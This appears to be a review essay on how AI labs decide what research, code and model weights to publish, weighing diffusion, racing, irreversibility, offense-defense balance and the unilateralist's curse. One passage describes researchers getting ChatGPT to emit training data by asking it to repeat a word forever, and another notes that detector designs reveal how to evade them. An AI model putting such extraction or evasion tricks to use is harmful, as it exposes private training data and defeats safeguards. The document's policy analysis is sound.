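# Publication policies and model-sharing decisions at AI labs: what the reviews recommend

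## What AI labs can share, and who has advised them

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies and institutes that build advanced AI models. A lab's publication policy sets out which research findings it makes public and who checks them first. Its model-sharing decisions determine who may use a finished model, on what terms, and whether anyone outside the lab may have a copy. Both affect safety because much AI research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. For example, voice-cloning software can help translate a film or help a swindler pose as someone's daughter on the phone.

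For most of the field's history, AI researchers shared their work by default. They posted papers on free archives, often with code and data, and in 2018 many of them protested against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that readers would have to pay for. Debate over withholding work intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI described a text-generating model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, while others thought it futile or suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following nine months. By 2023 it was disclosing less. In its report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety without saying how much each counted.

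### What there is to share

A project at a lab produces several things, and the lab can release each of them separately.

- Results: the finding itself, for instance that a model can now carry out some task. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, warns that in some cases even announcing a new capability could be dangerous.
- Training details: the recipe, which covers the model's design, the computing power, the settings and the order of the steps. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest that one such paper, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.
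- Code: the programs that prepare the data, run the training and operate the finished model. Code that trains on a single processor offers a malicious user much less than code that scales easily to hundreds.
- Data: the text, images or recordings from which the model learned. A lab can publish a small sample so that others can check its results, and keep the rest.
- Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model, and the lab cannot take them back. If anyone can download the weights, the model is an open-weight model, whether or not its code and data are public.
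- Use of the model: access through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which outside programs send requests and receive answers. The weights stay with the lab, which can limit use or cut it off. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish several styles of access, among them sampling (reading the model's outputs), inspecting its internals, and fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.
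- Safety findings: what the lab has learned about how its models fail or could do harm, such as a dangerous ability that turned up in testing or a trick that gets past a safeguard. Other developers need this knowledge to protect their own models. An attacker might use it as instructions.

### Content, timing and audience

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the release of research into three choices: what to release (content), when to release it (timing), and where and to whom to release it (distribution). Their companion paper on machine-made audio, video and text, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), describes the options for each choice.

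What a lab shares partly determines who could misuse the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that a finished program helps people with almost no technical skill or only a weak motive. Detailed information, such as training code, helps people who have some skill but no top researchers of their own. Publicity alone can help people who had never thought of the idea.

A lab can publish at once, fix a later date, hold the work and reconsider at set intervals, wait for an outside event such as another team publishing the same thing, or release weaker versions before stronger ones. It can share with the whole public or only with people who ask and are approved case by case. Ovadya and Whittlestone also imagine a system of clearances, in which a researcher who passes an audit can see everything up to a given level of risk, and informal communities of research groups that trust one another. The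 Partnership on AI adds terms of use, such as a contract that forbids passing a dataset on, but concedes that these may not stop someone determined to break them.

Suppose a lab finds a way to train language models to the usual standard with a third of the usual computing power. It could post a paper, the code and a set of weights on a public site on the same day, or it could tell nobody. It could also choose something in between, such as reporting the saving without explaining the method. It could give the code, in confidence, to four university groups that want to know whether training with less computing power weakens a model's safeguards. It could offer customers a model trained by the new method through an API, at a lower price. It could hold the paper back for nine months, or until a competitor announces the same discovery. The lab could also combine these options, for example by opening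 the API today, giving the four groups the code next month, publishing the paper next year and keeping the weights private.

Ovadya and Whittlestone's menu has seven options for content, five for timing and four for audience. Picking one from each gives 140 combinations, and there are more in practice because a real release can treat each part differently. Many of the combinations would make little sense, and the parts are not independent. In the example, rivals would learn from the API's low price that a cheaper method exists. Kembery and colleagues point out more generally that users may be able to use their access to one component of a model to extract information about another. The Partnership on AI describes a lab that withholds part of a study but misjudges which parts are harmless, and a student rebuilds the system from what the lab published.

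Labs were choosing what to share before misuse became a concern. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish a system that others can run, and that researchers choose which results to promote and to whom, often for practical or commercial reasons. A lab that limits a release for safety reasons is therefore using existing options for a new purpose.

### The main advisory works

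Whittlestone and Ovadya list four questions that remain once a lab knows its options: when each type of release is appropriate, what process should govern the decision, who should take part in it, and who should manage and pay for the whole arrangement. They leave all four open, and later writers have addressed them in different ways.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) and the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gave the first recommendations, mainly to researchers and to the conferences that select their papers. Work in 2023 focused on the labs. Wasil and colleagues wrote about how a lab should decide what to publish and share, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, discussed whether a lab should let anyone download its models.

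Most of the more recent advice is about releasing model weights. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) all advise developers on this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues have an obvious stake in the answer because three of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases weights. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, instead proposes rules for reporting safety research, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes taking decisions about access away from developers altogether.

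| Work | Year | Addressed to | Method | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Ovadya | 2019 | AI researchers, labs, conferences | Conceptual analysis | Treat release as a choice of content, timing and audience; experiment and share the outcomes |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | 2020 | Journals, conferences, researchers | Two workshops and staff analysis | Require impact statements; match scrutiny to risk |
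| Partnership on AI | 2021 | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals | Meetings over two years; study of other fields | Think about harm early; judge risk separately from merit |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2023 | AI labs | Reading of practice in four fields | Review boards, questionnaires, responsive release |
| Seger and colleagues | 2023 | Developers, standards bodies, governments | Analysis of risks, benefits and alternatives | Keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first |
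| Kembery and colleagues | 2024 | Evaluators, companies, governments, international bodies | Position paper | Test the risks of each style of access; publish access policies |
| *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* | 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Standards guidance | Try staged release or structured access before releasing weights |
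| *Beyond the Binary* | 2026 | Open-weight developers, among others | Policy proposal | Limit downloads of the riskiest models to verified researchers |
| Navaie | 2026 | Publication venues, funders, labs | Literature synthesis and small pilot | Log what is withheld, and name the people who decided |
| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | 2026 | Regulators | Policy proposal | Let regulators run tiers of access based on users' purpose and safety |
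| Tse and colleagues | 2026 | Developers of leading open-weight models | Adaptation of an existing risk framework | Set stricter danger thresholds before releasing weights |

In the table, responsive release means keeping a time-stamped finding private until another team publishes something similar or a set time passes. Staged release means putting out weaker versions of a model first, and structured access means letting people use a model without giving them its weights.

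The 2019 division still fits Navaie's proposal, which has four levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, everything is public. The second removes sensitive details (a choice of content), the third restricts material to vetted outsiders (a choice of audience), and the fourth delays release (a choice of timing). Navaie calls this a ladder, but the levels differ in kind, and a lab might reasonably want two or three of them at once.

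### Advice to researchers and conferences

The Montreal report grew out of two workshops that the institute held with the Partnership on AI in May 2020. It has six recommendations. Publishers should develop tools, such as panels of outside experts, for making difficult decisions, and should allow extra pages for negative results. A network of peers should assess new models while imagining themselves in other people's social positions. Authors should have to publish the results they expect before starting a project. They should also have to include a statement of their work's broader impact, as NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had just begun to require. The sixth recommendation is to rebuild peer review so that riskier papers face tougher requirements.

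For that last step, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sketches a calculation. Each possible risk has a weight based on how bad it would be. A reviewer rates the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the products. For example, two risks with weights of 10 and 3 and likelihoods of 1 and 4 would give a total of 22. The journal then averages the reviewers' totals. If the average is above a threshold, the journal rejects the paper, sends it to outside experts for further review or imposes stricter conditions. The institute does not specify the weights or the threshold. The total also rises with the number of risks a reviewer thinks of, so the decision would depend partly on how imaginative a paper's reviewers are.

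A year later the Partnership on AI addressed two of its six recommendations to each of three groups:

1. Researchers should report what their work contributes and why they did it, its likely consequences, and the computing power it took. The last figure gives an idea of what a malicious group would need to train something similar.
2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
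3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should praise people who point out such harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with the consequences of their work.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

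The separation between the last two matters because authors would list fewer dangers if doing so could get their papers rejected. The Partnership therefore wants reviewers to reward a frank discussion, and it warns the risk panel against relying on that discussion alone. It also acknowledges that asking for more reflection from authors who make larger contributions may lead some to play their contributions down, and that a careful account of possible misuse might guide someone planning it.

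Most of this advice depends on conferences and journals, and it is unclear how much influence they have over commercial labs. The Montreal authors considered the objection that strict norms would drive risky research underground, and replied that researchers at both universities and companies need reputable publications to advance their careers. That seems right for a doctoral student, but much less convincing for a company that can announce a model on its own website or has decided to publish very little. The Partnership acknowledges that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, and it can only encourage authors to supply the extra information voluntarily. Its third and fourth recommendations apply inside a lab, but they don't specify who should have a say over a release.

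### The method of the Wasil review

Wasil and colleagues start from that gap. None of the four authors listed an affiliation with a major lab. They drew on how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle sensitive information, and on existing practice in AI, to develop three proposals for labs: a board of safety staff that reviews releases, a questionnaire about catastrophic risk, and responsive release. They don't describe how they searched for sources or decided which to include. They cover government policy only in the United States and the United Kingdom, explaining that the leading labs were there. This is a larger omission now than it was in 2023, because Chinese developers are now releasing leading open-weight models.

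Reading of this kind can turn up ideas and show that people elsewhere have found an arrangement workable enough to adopt, but it cannot show that the arrangement would reduce harm at an AI lab. The authors tested none of their proposals, and they report no results from similar arrangements that already existed, such as a DeepMind committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. The existence of a practice also doesn't prove that it works in its own field. Ovadya and Whittlestone had given the same warning about their own comparisons in 2019.

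The review also borrows loosely in places. It names the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, as an inspiration for both the review board and responsive release. That doctrine is law, whereas a lab could adopt or drop either proposal by choice. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling each proposal "gameable" and saying that all three rely in part on labs being sincerely committed to reducing catastrophic risk.

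Later work has done little to fill the gap. At the end of 2024, Kembery and colleagues still found that advice on access often rested on theoretical risks and benefits, and they asked evaluators to begin measuring how each style of access changes what a model can do. Navaie tested a rubric for scoring how well safety papers document their claims. Scores for eight papers showed substantial agreement between raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). So people can apply the rubric consistently, but nobody yet knows whether following it makes a harmful release less likely.

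## The safety argument for publishing less

The safety argument for withholding AI research is that published findings help other developers, including careless and hostile ones. As more developers become able to build powerful AI, they compete harder and have less patience for safety work. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a lab that withholds a finding can still publish it later. And when a finding could help both attackers and defenders, attackers may gain more from it. Wasil and colleagues base their recommendations on the claims about other developers, competition and irreversibility, while the claim about attackers comes from work on security. The whole argument assumes that withholding research gains a useful amount of time.

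### What other developers gained from GPT-3

The fullest evidence on how publication helps other developers concerns GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier used public records and conversations with about 30 experts to trace how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful copy of GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, Meta's OPT-175B, came out after 23 months and scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

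DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't realize how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow, until they saw GPT-3. Less wealthy groups could read the same papers, but they still had to pay for the computing power and find people who had trained models that large. Cottier puts the computing bill for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, at about $49 million. Meta's bill for its copy was about $6 million.

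In the same series, Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) looks more closely at what sped up the imitators. The estimates below come from the two pieces, and Cottier thought each range was 90% likely to contain the true figure. GPT-NeoX-20B is a smaller model by EleutherAI, an independent research collective that was trying to replicate GPT-3.

| Information | Estimated effect | Range |
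|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | Brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Published training settings | Cut the computing cost of copying a model like GPT-3 by 8% | 1% to 20% |
| Lack of public training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Lack of public training code | Delayed Meta's copy by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
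| Lack of large public datasets and the code to prepare them | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These figures support the claim that publication helps other developers, but they are weaker evidence that it helps careless or hostile ones. An 8% discount is little help to a group that is $6 million short. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, no university, very small company, independent group or state lab had publicly produced such a model on its own.

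But copying GPT-3 was getting cheaper. Meta's final training run cost roughly a seventh of OpenAI's, largely because of better chips. Published methods and free software had also made the work easier. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper then showed how to match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing power. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes the next copy easier, even while the best model stays private. For example, both Meta and EleutherAI used training code released by the chip maker NVIDIA.

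Withholding the GPT-3 paper might not have achieved much by itself. Interest in the model jumped only after the paper's release, when people with access to OpenAI's API began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor encouraging imitators, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. A lab that keeps its methods secret but launches an impressive product can therefore still show rivals what to aim for.

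Most of these numbers are educated guesses, and Cottier warns that many of the main conclusions rest on argument and intuition. The sample is also small, with nine models of one type. One researcher thought GPT-3 had led other labs to build larger models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. But Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that colleagues there had already begun scaling up, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

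### More competitors and a tighter race

Whether more capable competitors make AI more dangerous depends on how they compete. Wasil and colleagues imagine 20 major labs, all within three months of catching up with the leader. With so many close rivals, an incautious lab is more likely to finish first. Every lab also knows how close the others are, so careful labs cut back on safety to keep up. This lowers average caution, which increases the pressure further.

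This argument draws on *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if labs promptly released their code and ideas. With the same algorithms, labs would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them could work near the frontier. The leading lab could then no longer pause to make its system safe without losing its lead. If the safety work took six months and rivals were three months behind, they would overtake it. It would also fall behind if it accepted a safety measure that weakened its system, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards.

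Bostrom favors openness more than this might suggest. For the near term, he considers "pretty much any form of increased openness" desirable, because it spreads useful technology. His worry about sharing science and code concerns the final stage of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that stage is a long way off, whatever a lab publishes today will have spread by then anyway. The Wasil review applies his argument to the labs of 2023 without discussing how near the final stage is, though how well the argument applies depends on this. Bostrom's reason for worrying less about early openness has weakened as AI has advanced.

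Wasil and colleagues also require that the leading labs be relatively responsible. Otherwise, secrecy protects a careless leader from more careful rivals. A lab is badly placed to judge whether it meets this condition, because, as Bostrom remarks, most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are. He also sees a benefit in openness, which makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but he thinks the political effects of a tighter race increase the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster overall.

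Openness might even reduce the pressure to race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI, whoever wins, have less reason to put speed before safety. This only works if rivals believe that the sharing will continue. Bostrom points out that a lab cannot assure them of this while keeping the option of becoming less open later, which a cautious lab would want.

The case for publishing less also depends on the type of information. Bostrom favours openness about a lab's goals, and about its safety methods if sharing them does not reveal too much else. He is less sure about capabilities. Information about them would help governments and the public prepare, but in one simple model of the AI race it makes competitors take more risks. The response to GPT-3 gives some support to that worry.

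The race argument is therefore most convincing when a leading lab withholds its methods and uses its lead to do safety work. If the lab uses its lead to build a more powerful model instead, withholding the methods has slowed its rivals without making anyone more careful.

### Whether a lab can undo its silence

Wasil and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw a finding once it is public, and that trying to hide it may draw more attention to it. A lab that has not published a finding can still do so at any time. They think a lab should take this asymmetry into account when it is deeply uncertain about the consequences of publishing. Bostrom similarly argues in a note that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a lab that starts out open gives up something valuable.

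The value of delaying publication depends on what the lab will learn while it waits. Suppose publishing a finding would do 1 unit of good a month but carries a one-in-ten chance of permanent harm worth 100 units. Waiting six months forgoes 6 units of good. If the lab uses those months to run tests that will settle whether the danger is real, it can avoid an expected loss of 10 units, so waiting is worthwhile. If nobody runs any tests, the lab loses the 6 units and then faces the same decision with the same information.

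Late disclosure can also do lasting harm. Suppose a lab discovers that a common way of training models leaves a hidden weakness, and says nothing for a year. Other developers keep using the method, customers build services on the resulting models, and criminals who found the weakness on their own exploit it. The lab can still publish after a year, but doing so won't return the victims' money or easily get the flawed models out of use.

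A lab that waits to publish can also lose influence over how a finding is released. If another team publishes first, with working code and no warnings, the lab can no longer make the careful release it had planned. Cottier doubts that this reason for publishing early usually justifies the risk, since the damage from speeding up AI could outweigh the benefit of setting a good example. He advises developers to check whether they are really in a race to publish.

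Irreversibility is a good reason to pause before releasing something that could do severe and permanent harm, but it does little to support a general preference for withholding research. It works badly for findings about dangers that already exist, because each month of delay may leave more people exposed.

### Attackers and defenders

Many findings can help both people who want to do harm and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a framework for estimating which side gains more. They begin with two questions about attackers:

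- Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other? If so, publication adds little. Debates about model weights use a similar idea, under the name of marginal risk.
- Can attackers use it? They have to notice the research, understand it and supply whatever else the attack needs. Some defensive findings also convert into attacks, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

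The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem?
- Does a good solution exist?
- How hard is it to put the solution into use everywhere?

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not skilled enough to make it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what a lab publishes. An original insight mostly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, as DeepMind and Google had with GPT-3. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

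Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software is often justified, at least after warning the company that can fix it. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway. A programmer can often fix it completely within weeks, and an automatic update can deliver the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning during the argument over GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington relied on it when publishing Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for holding back models that he considered harmless. When his own team released one, he accepted that such models were dangerous and argued that defenders needed access to them for that reason.

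Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than code. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. They succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can replace. Warning people to distrust what they read and hear may also make them stop believing things that are true.

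Attackers can train their systems to evade detectors, which weakens the argument that the same research helps people build them. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical. Catching the false chief executive might have required monitoring telephone calls, a lot of computing power and a tolerance for false alarms about ordinary conversations.

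Some defenders also need publication less than attackers do. Facebook, for instance, employs many AI researchers, who may well discover a paper's findings on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from these points that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

The argument is strongest for fraud and propaganda. It is weaker where attackers use AI to find flaws in software, because an update can fix those flaws if someone writes and installs it in time. Shevlane and Dafoe rely on examples rather than measurements and call their analysis preliminary. They also leave out every benefit of publication other than security, so a lab that used their framework and found that a paper would help attackers more than defenders would still have to weigh the paper's other benefits against the harm.

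### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people who weigh all this carefully will sometimes misjudge it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such mistakes become more likely to matter when any one of several people can act alone. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-19th century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

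Suppose that N labs have each discovered the same dangerous method. Publishing it would do more harm than good, and every lab wants to publish only if that would be beneficial. Each has a probability p of wrongly deciding that it would be, and so a probability 1 − p of holding back. If the labs make their errors independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

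1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05, this comes to 23% for 5 labs and 64% for 20. The table gives the results for other values.

| Chance that each lab misjudges | 1 lab | 5 labs | 20 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labs err independently. AI labs read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and may consult the same experts, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance that at least one of the 20 labs publishes would stay at 5%, the same as for a single lab. If their errors were partly shared, it would usually be between 5% and 64%. Labs also differ in how readily they publish. If 19 labs each had a 1% chance of publishing and the last had a 50% chance, the chance that at least one publishes would be 59%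 with independent errors, mostly because of that one lab.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Labs could share their evidence, vote or defer to an existing institution. A lab that cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1, even though any value above zero would be good.

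The curse can also lead to too much secrecy. Suppose that each of ten reviewers can block a paper that should be published, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it. By the same formula, the paper has a 40% chance of being blocked.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with the same access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum essay, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that acting alone may have helped in the past because people were too deferential, whereas modern science rewards whoever is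 first. That reply is persuasive for a lab announcing a new capability, which brings fame and investment, but much less so for an employee exposing something that a lab would prefer to hide.

Wasil and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse differently, arguing that even if 90% of the groups trying to build human-level AI are highly safety-conscious, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy powerful models. In the original, everyone wants the best outcome and the person who acts has made the most optimistic mistake, whereas a careless developer may understand the risk and accept it. The review's argument is closer to Scott Alexander's in *Should AI Be Open* (2015), a blog essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, where he warns that open-source AI would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

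The two problems need different solutions. Sharing evidence or holding a vote might restrain a lab that has misjudged the danger. Neither would do much to stop a lab that doesn't care about the danger, so other labs would have to keep the dangerous material away from it. The original curse makes this hard for any single lab to do alone. If 20 labs have the same finding and there is a 64% chance that at least one will publish it, the other 19 may achieve little by staying silent.

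### How much time withholding buys

A lab that withholds a result on its own gains, at most, the time until another team finds the same result and publishes or misuses it. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had kept its papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it private, another group would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI did delay the GPT-3 paper, by roughly four months on his estimate, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine. Both seem to have done so partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays slowed imitators significantly but did not work out by how much. He quotes a senior member of OpenAI who said "it's months, it doesn't really count" in an earlier interview, after describing the stress of waiting while a rival might publish first.

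A more recent case suggests that the gap can be much shorter. In his November 2026 blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, November 23. This conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns which quantities a computer can work out with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

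If Anthropic had withheld its proof and OpenAI had still published on the same day, the result would have stayed secret for only a few hours longer. But OpenAI might have finished its proof earlier and released it because Anthropic had gone first, in which case withholding Anthropic's proof could have kept the result secret for longer. The case does show that by that day both companies had the result, and neither could have kept it secret on its own.

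Gaps are likely to be shorter when the target is well known. VP ≠ VNP was such a target, and two labs with very capable models could both aim at it. GPT-3 was more of a surprise. Cottier estimates that it arrived 11 months earlier (range 5 to 17) than expected from the trend in computing power, mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more than its rivals on an uncertain bet. A lab can probably expect a longer lead on an idea that few others have thought worth trying, though that lead may shrink as more labs use AI to search for new ideas.

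How long a withheld result stays secret depends on how often other teams find it and how likely they are to publish it. Suppose a new team finds the result every three months, and each has the same chance of publishing it, whatever the others do. If every team publishes, the result stays secret for three months. If each has a one-in-two chance of publishing, it stays secret for six months on average, and if each has a one-in-ten chance, for two and a half years. In general, the average delay is the time between discoveries divided by the chance that a discoverer publishes. Leaks, theft or misuse by one of the discoverers would shorten the delay.

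Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon. If every lab reasons that way, every lab publishes, and the prediction comes true because they all believed it. They advise researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is sensible for people writing a common rule, but a lab whose competitors have agreed to nothing also has to estimate what withholding its work will achieve. If others are about to make the same finding, withholding it may delay publication by a few weeks. That delay can still be worthwhile if someone needs the time to repair a weakness. Without such a plan, the lab gives up the credit and benefits of publication, and nobody uses the extra time.

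## What openness provides, and how commercial secrecy differs from caution

Advocates of openness argue that when a lab withholds a finding, outsiders cannot check its results, other researchers cannot build on them, safety researchers elsewhere miss faults they might have found, and control over AI ends up with fewer people. These claims are unevenly supported and call for different kinds of openness.

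### What others do with published work

Google DeepMind announced in a paper that its AI had found millions of new materials. In 2024, 404 Media quoted a critic who had seen in it "many examples of predicted materials that are clearly nonsensical". Nobody outside the company could have said so if DeepMind had announced the number but kept the predictions private. Openness helped people find the problem, but only after the paper had come out. The material outsiders need also depends on the claim. A chemist can judge a list of compounds by reading it, but checking a language model's test score requires the test questions and a way to run the model.

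The claim about shared progress has two famous examples, both from Google. One is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The other is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper.

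AlphaFold2 mostly helped biologists, while the transformer paper helped everyone who wanted to build a language model, including the companies that now compete with Google. The transformer paper is a clear case of the diffusion that worries Wasil and colleagues. Openness does spread progress, but this counts in its favour only if people should want that kind of progress to spread.

Outside researchers do find faults, sometimes using only the public product rather than a publication. Google researchers discovered that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it would eventually output pieces of its training data. Because OpenAI had not disclosed what was in the training set, they had to confirm this by comparing the output with a huge collection of web text. 404 Media reported that OpenAI responded by treating such requests as a violation of its terms of service. A company can narrow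 access to its product in this way whenever it likes. Other questions, such as how often people come to harm when using a chatbot, depend on records of real use that companies seldom share.

The fourth claim, about power, is the hardest to test. Whittlestone and Ovadya see concentrated power as a risk of caution, since limits on release could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. But publishing papers doesn't remove that advantage on its own. DeepMind published freely in 2022, when, according to Sifted, it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, ahead of Stanford and Berkeley, but readers still needed money to use that research.

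Neil Thompson, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, compares AI with the drug industry, where universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. He thinks AI is harder to divide this way because anyone who wants to add a function to a system like ChatGPT has to build on the whole model. If he is right, a university gains less from a paper about a large model than from access to the model. Open publication still prevents a situation in which only a few companies know what AI can do and governments have to rely on what those companies tell them.

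### Why scientists share and companies may not

Sociologists call the expectation that scientists will share their findings the "communist norm", which treats knowledge as common property. In a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists that Louis and colleagues published in 2001, 91% agreed that researchers should share all their relevant data. Scientists also compete to be first, so it is not obvious why they would follow such a norm. Two philosophers of science, Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen, have built models in which even scientists who care only about credit have reason to share.

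In Strevens's model, research groups race towards a discovery and the winner takes all the credit. Sharing information makes each group more likely to succeed. A selfish group also cares about its chance of beating a rival that would have made the discovery too, and Strevens shows that sharing does not change this chance as long as it speeds up every group in the same proportion.

Suppose a strong group makes an average of two discoveries a year and a weak group makes one, at random times. The strong group has a two-in-three chance of making the next discovery first, and the average wait for that discovery is four months. If the groups share everything and both rates double, the wait falls to two months and the strong group's chance stays at two in three, so it loses nothing by sharing. But if the weak group learns more from the exchange, so that both groups now make three discoveries a year,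 the wait still falls to two months but the strong group's chance drops to one in two. The strong group would have done better not to share, and if it doesn't, the weak group has no reason to share either.

In Heesen's model, a scientist working on a project with several stages can publish each completed stage and take the credit, or hide it and get a head start on the next. Publishing is the better choice if the credit for each stage matches its difficulty, or if early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones.

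Whether a team does better by publishing or hiding an intermediate result depends on how the rewards are divided. In a simple example, two equally fast teams are working on a project with two equally hard stages and a total credit of 1. Your team has just finished the first stage, and the other team publishes whenever it can. If you publish, you get the credit for the first stage and an even chance of the credit for the second. If you hide the result, you have an even chance of finishing the second stage before your rival finishes the first and getting all the credit. Otherwise, your rival gets the credit for the first stage, and you have an even chance of the credit for the second.

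| Credit for first and second stage | Expected credit if you publish | Expected credit if you hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.725 |

In this example, publishing is better only if the first stage earns more than a third of the credit. That may well be true for a university biologist. An AI company gets most of its reward in the last stage, when it has something to sell. A company at the front of the field also has more to teach its rivals than to learn from them, so it does not meet the condition in Strevens's model. Neither model gives a reason to expect openness from a leading lab, even if the lab has never thought about danger.

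The models' results are more encouraging for safety research. A method that makes an AI model less likely to deceive its users will rarely decide who wins the race, so a lab loses little by sharing it. Some safety methods are exceptions because they also make an AI model more useful and therefore easier to sell.

### What AI researchers thought in 2019

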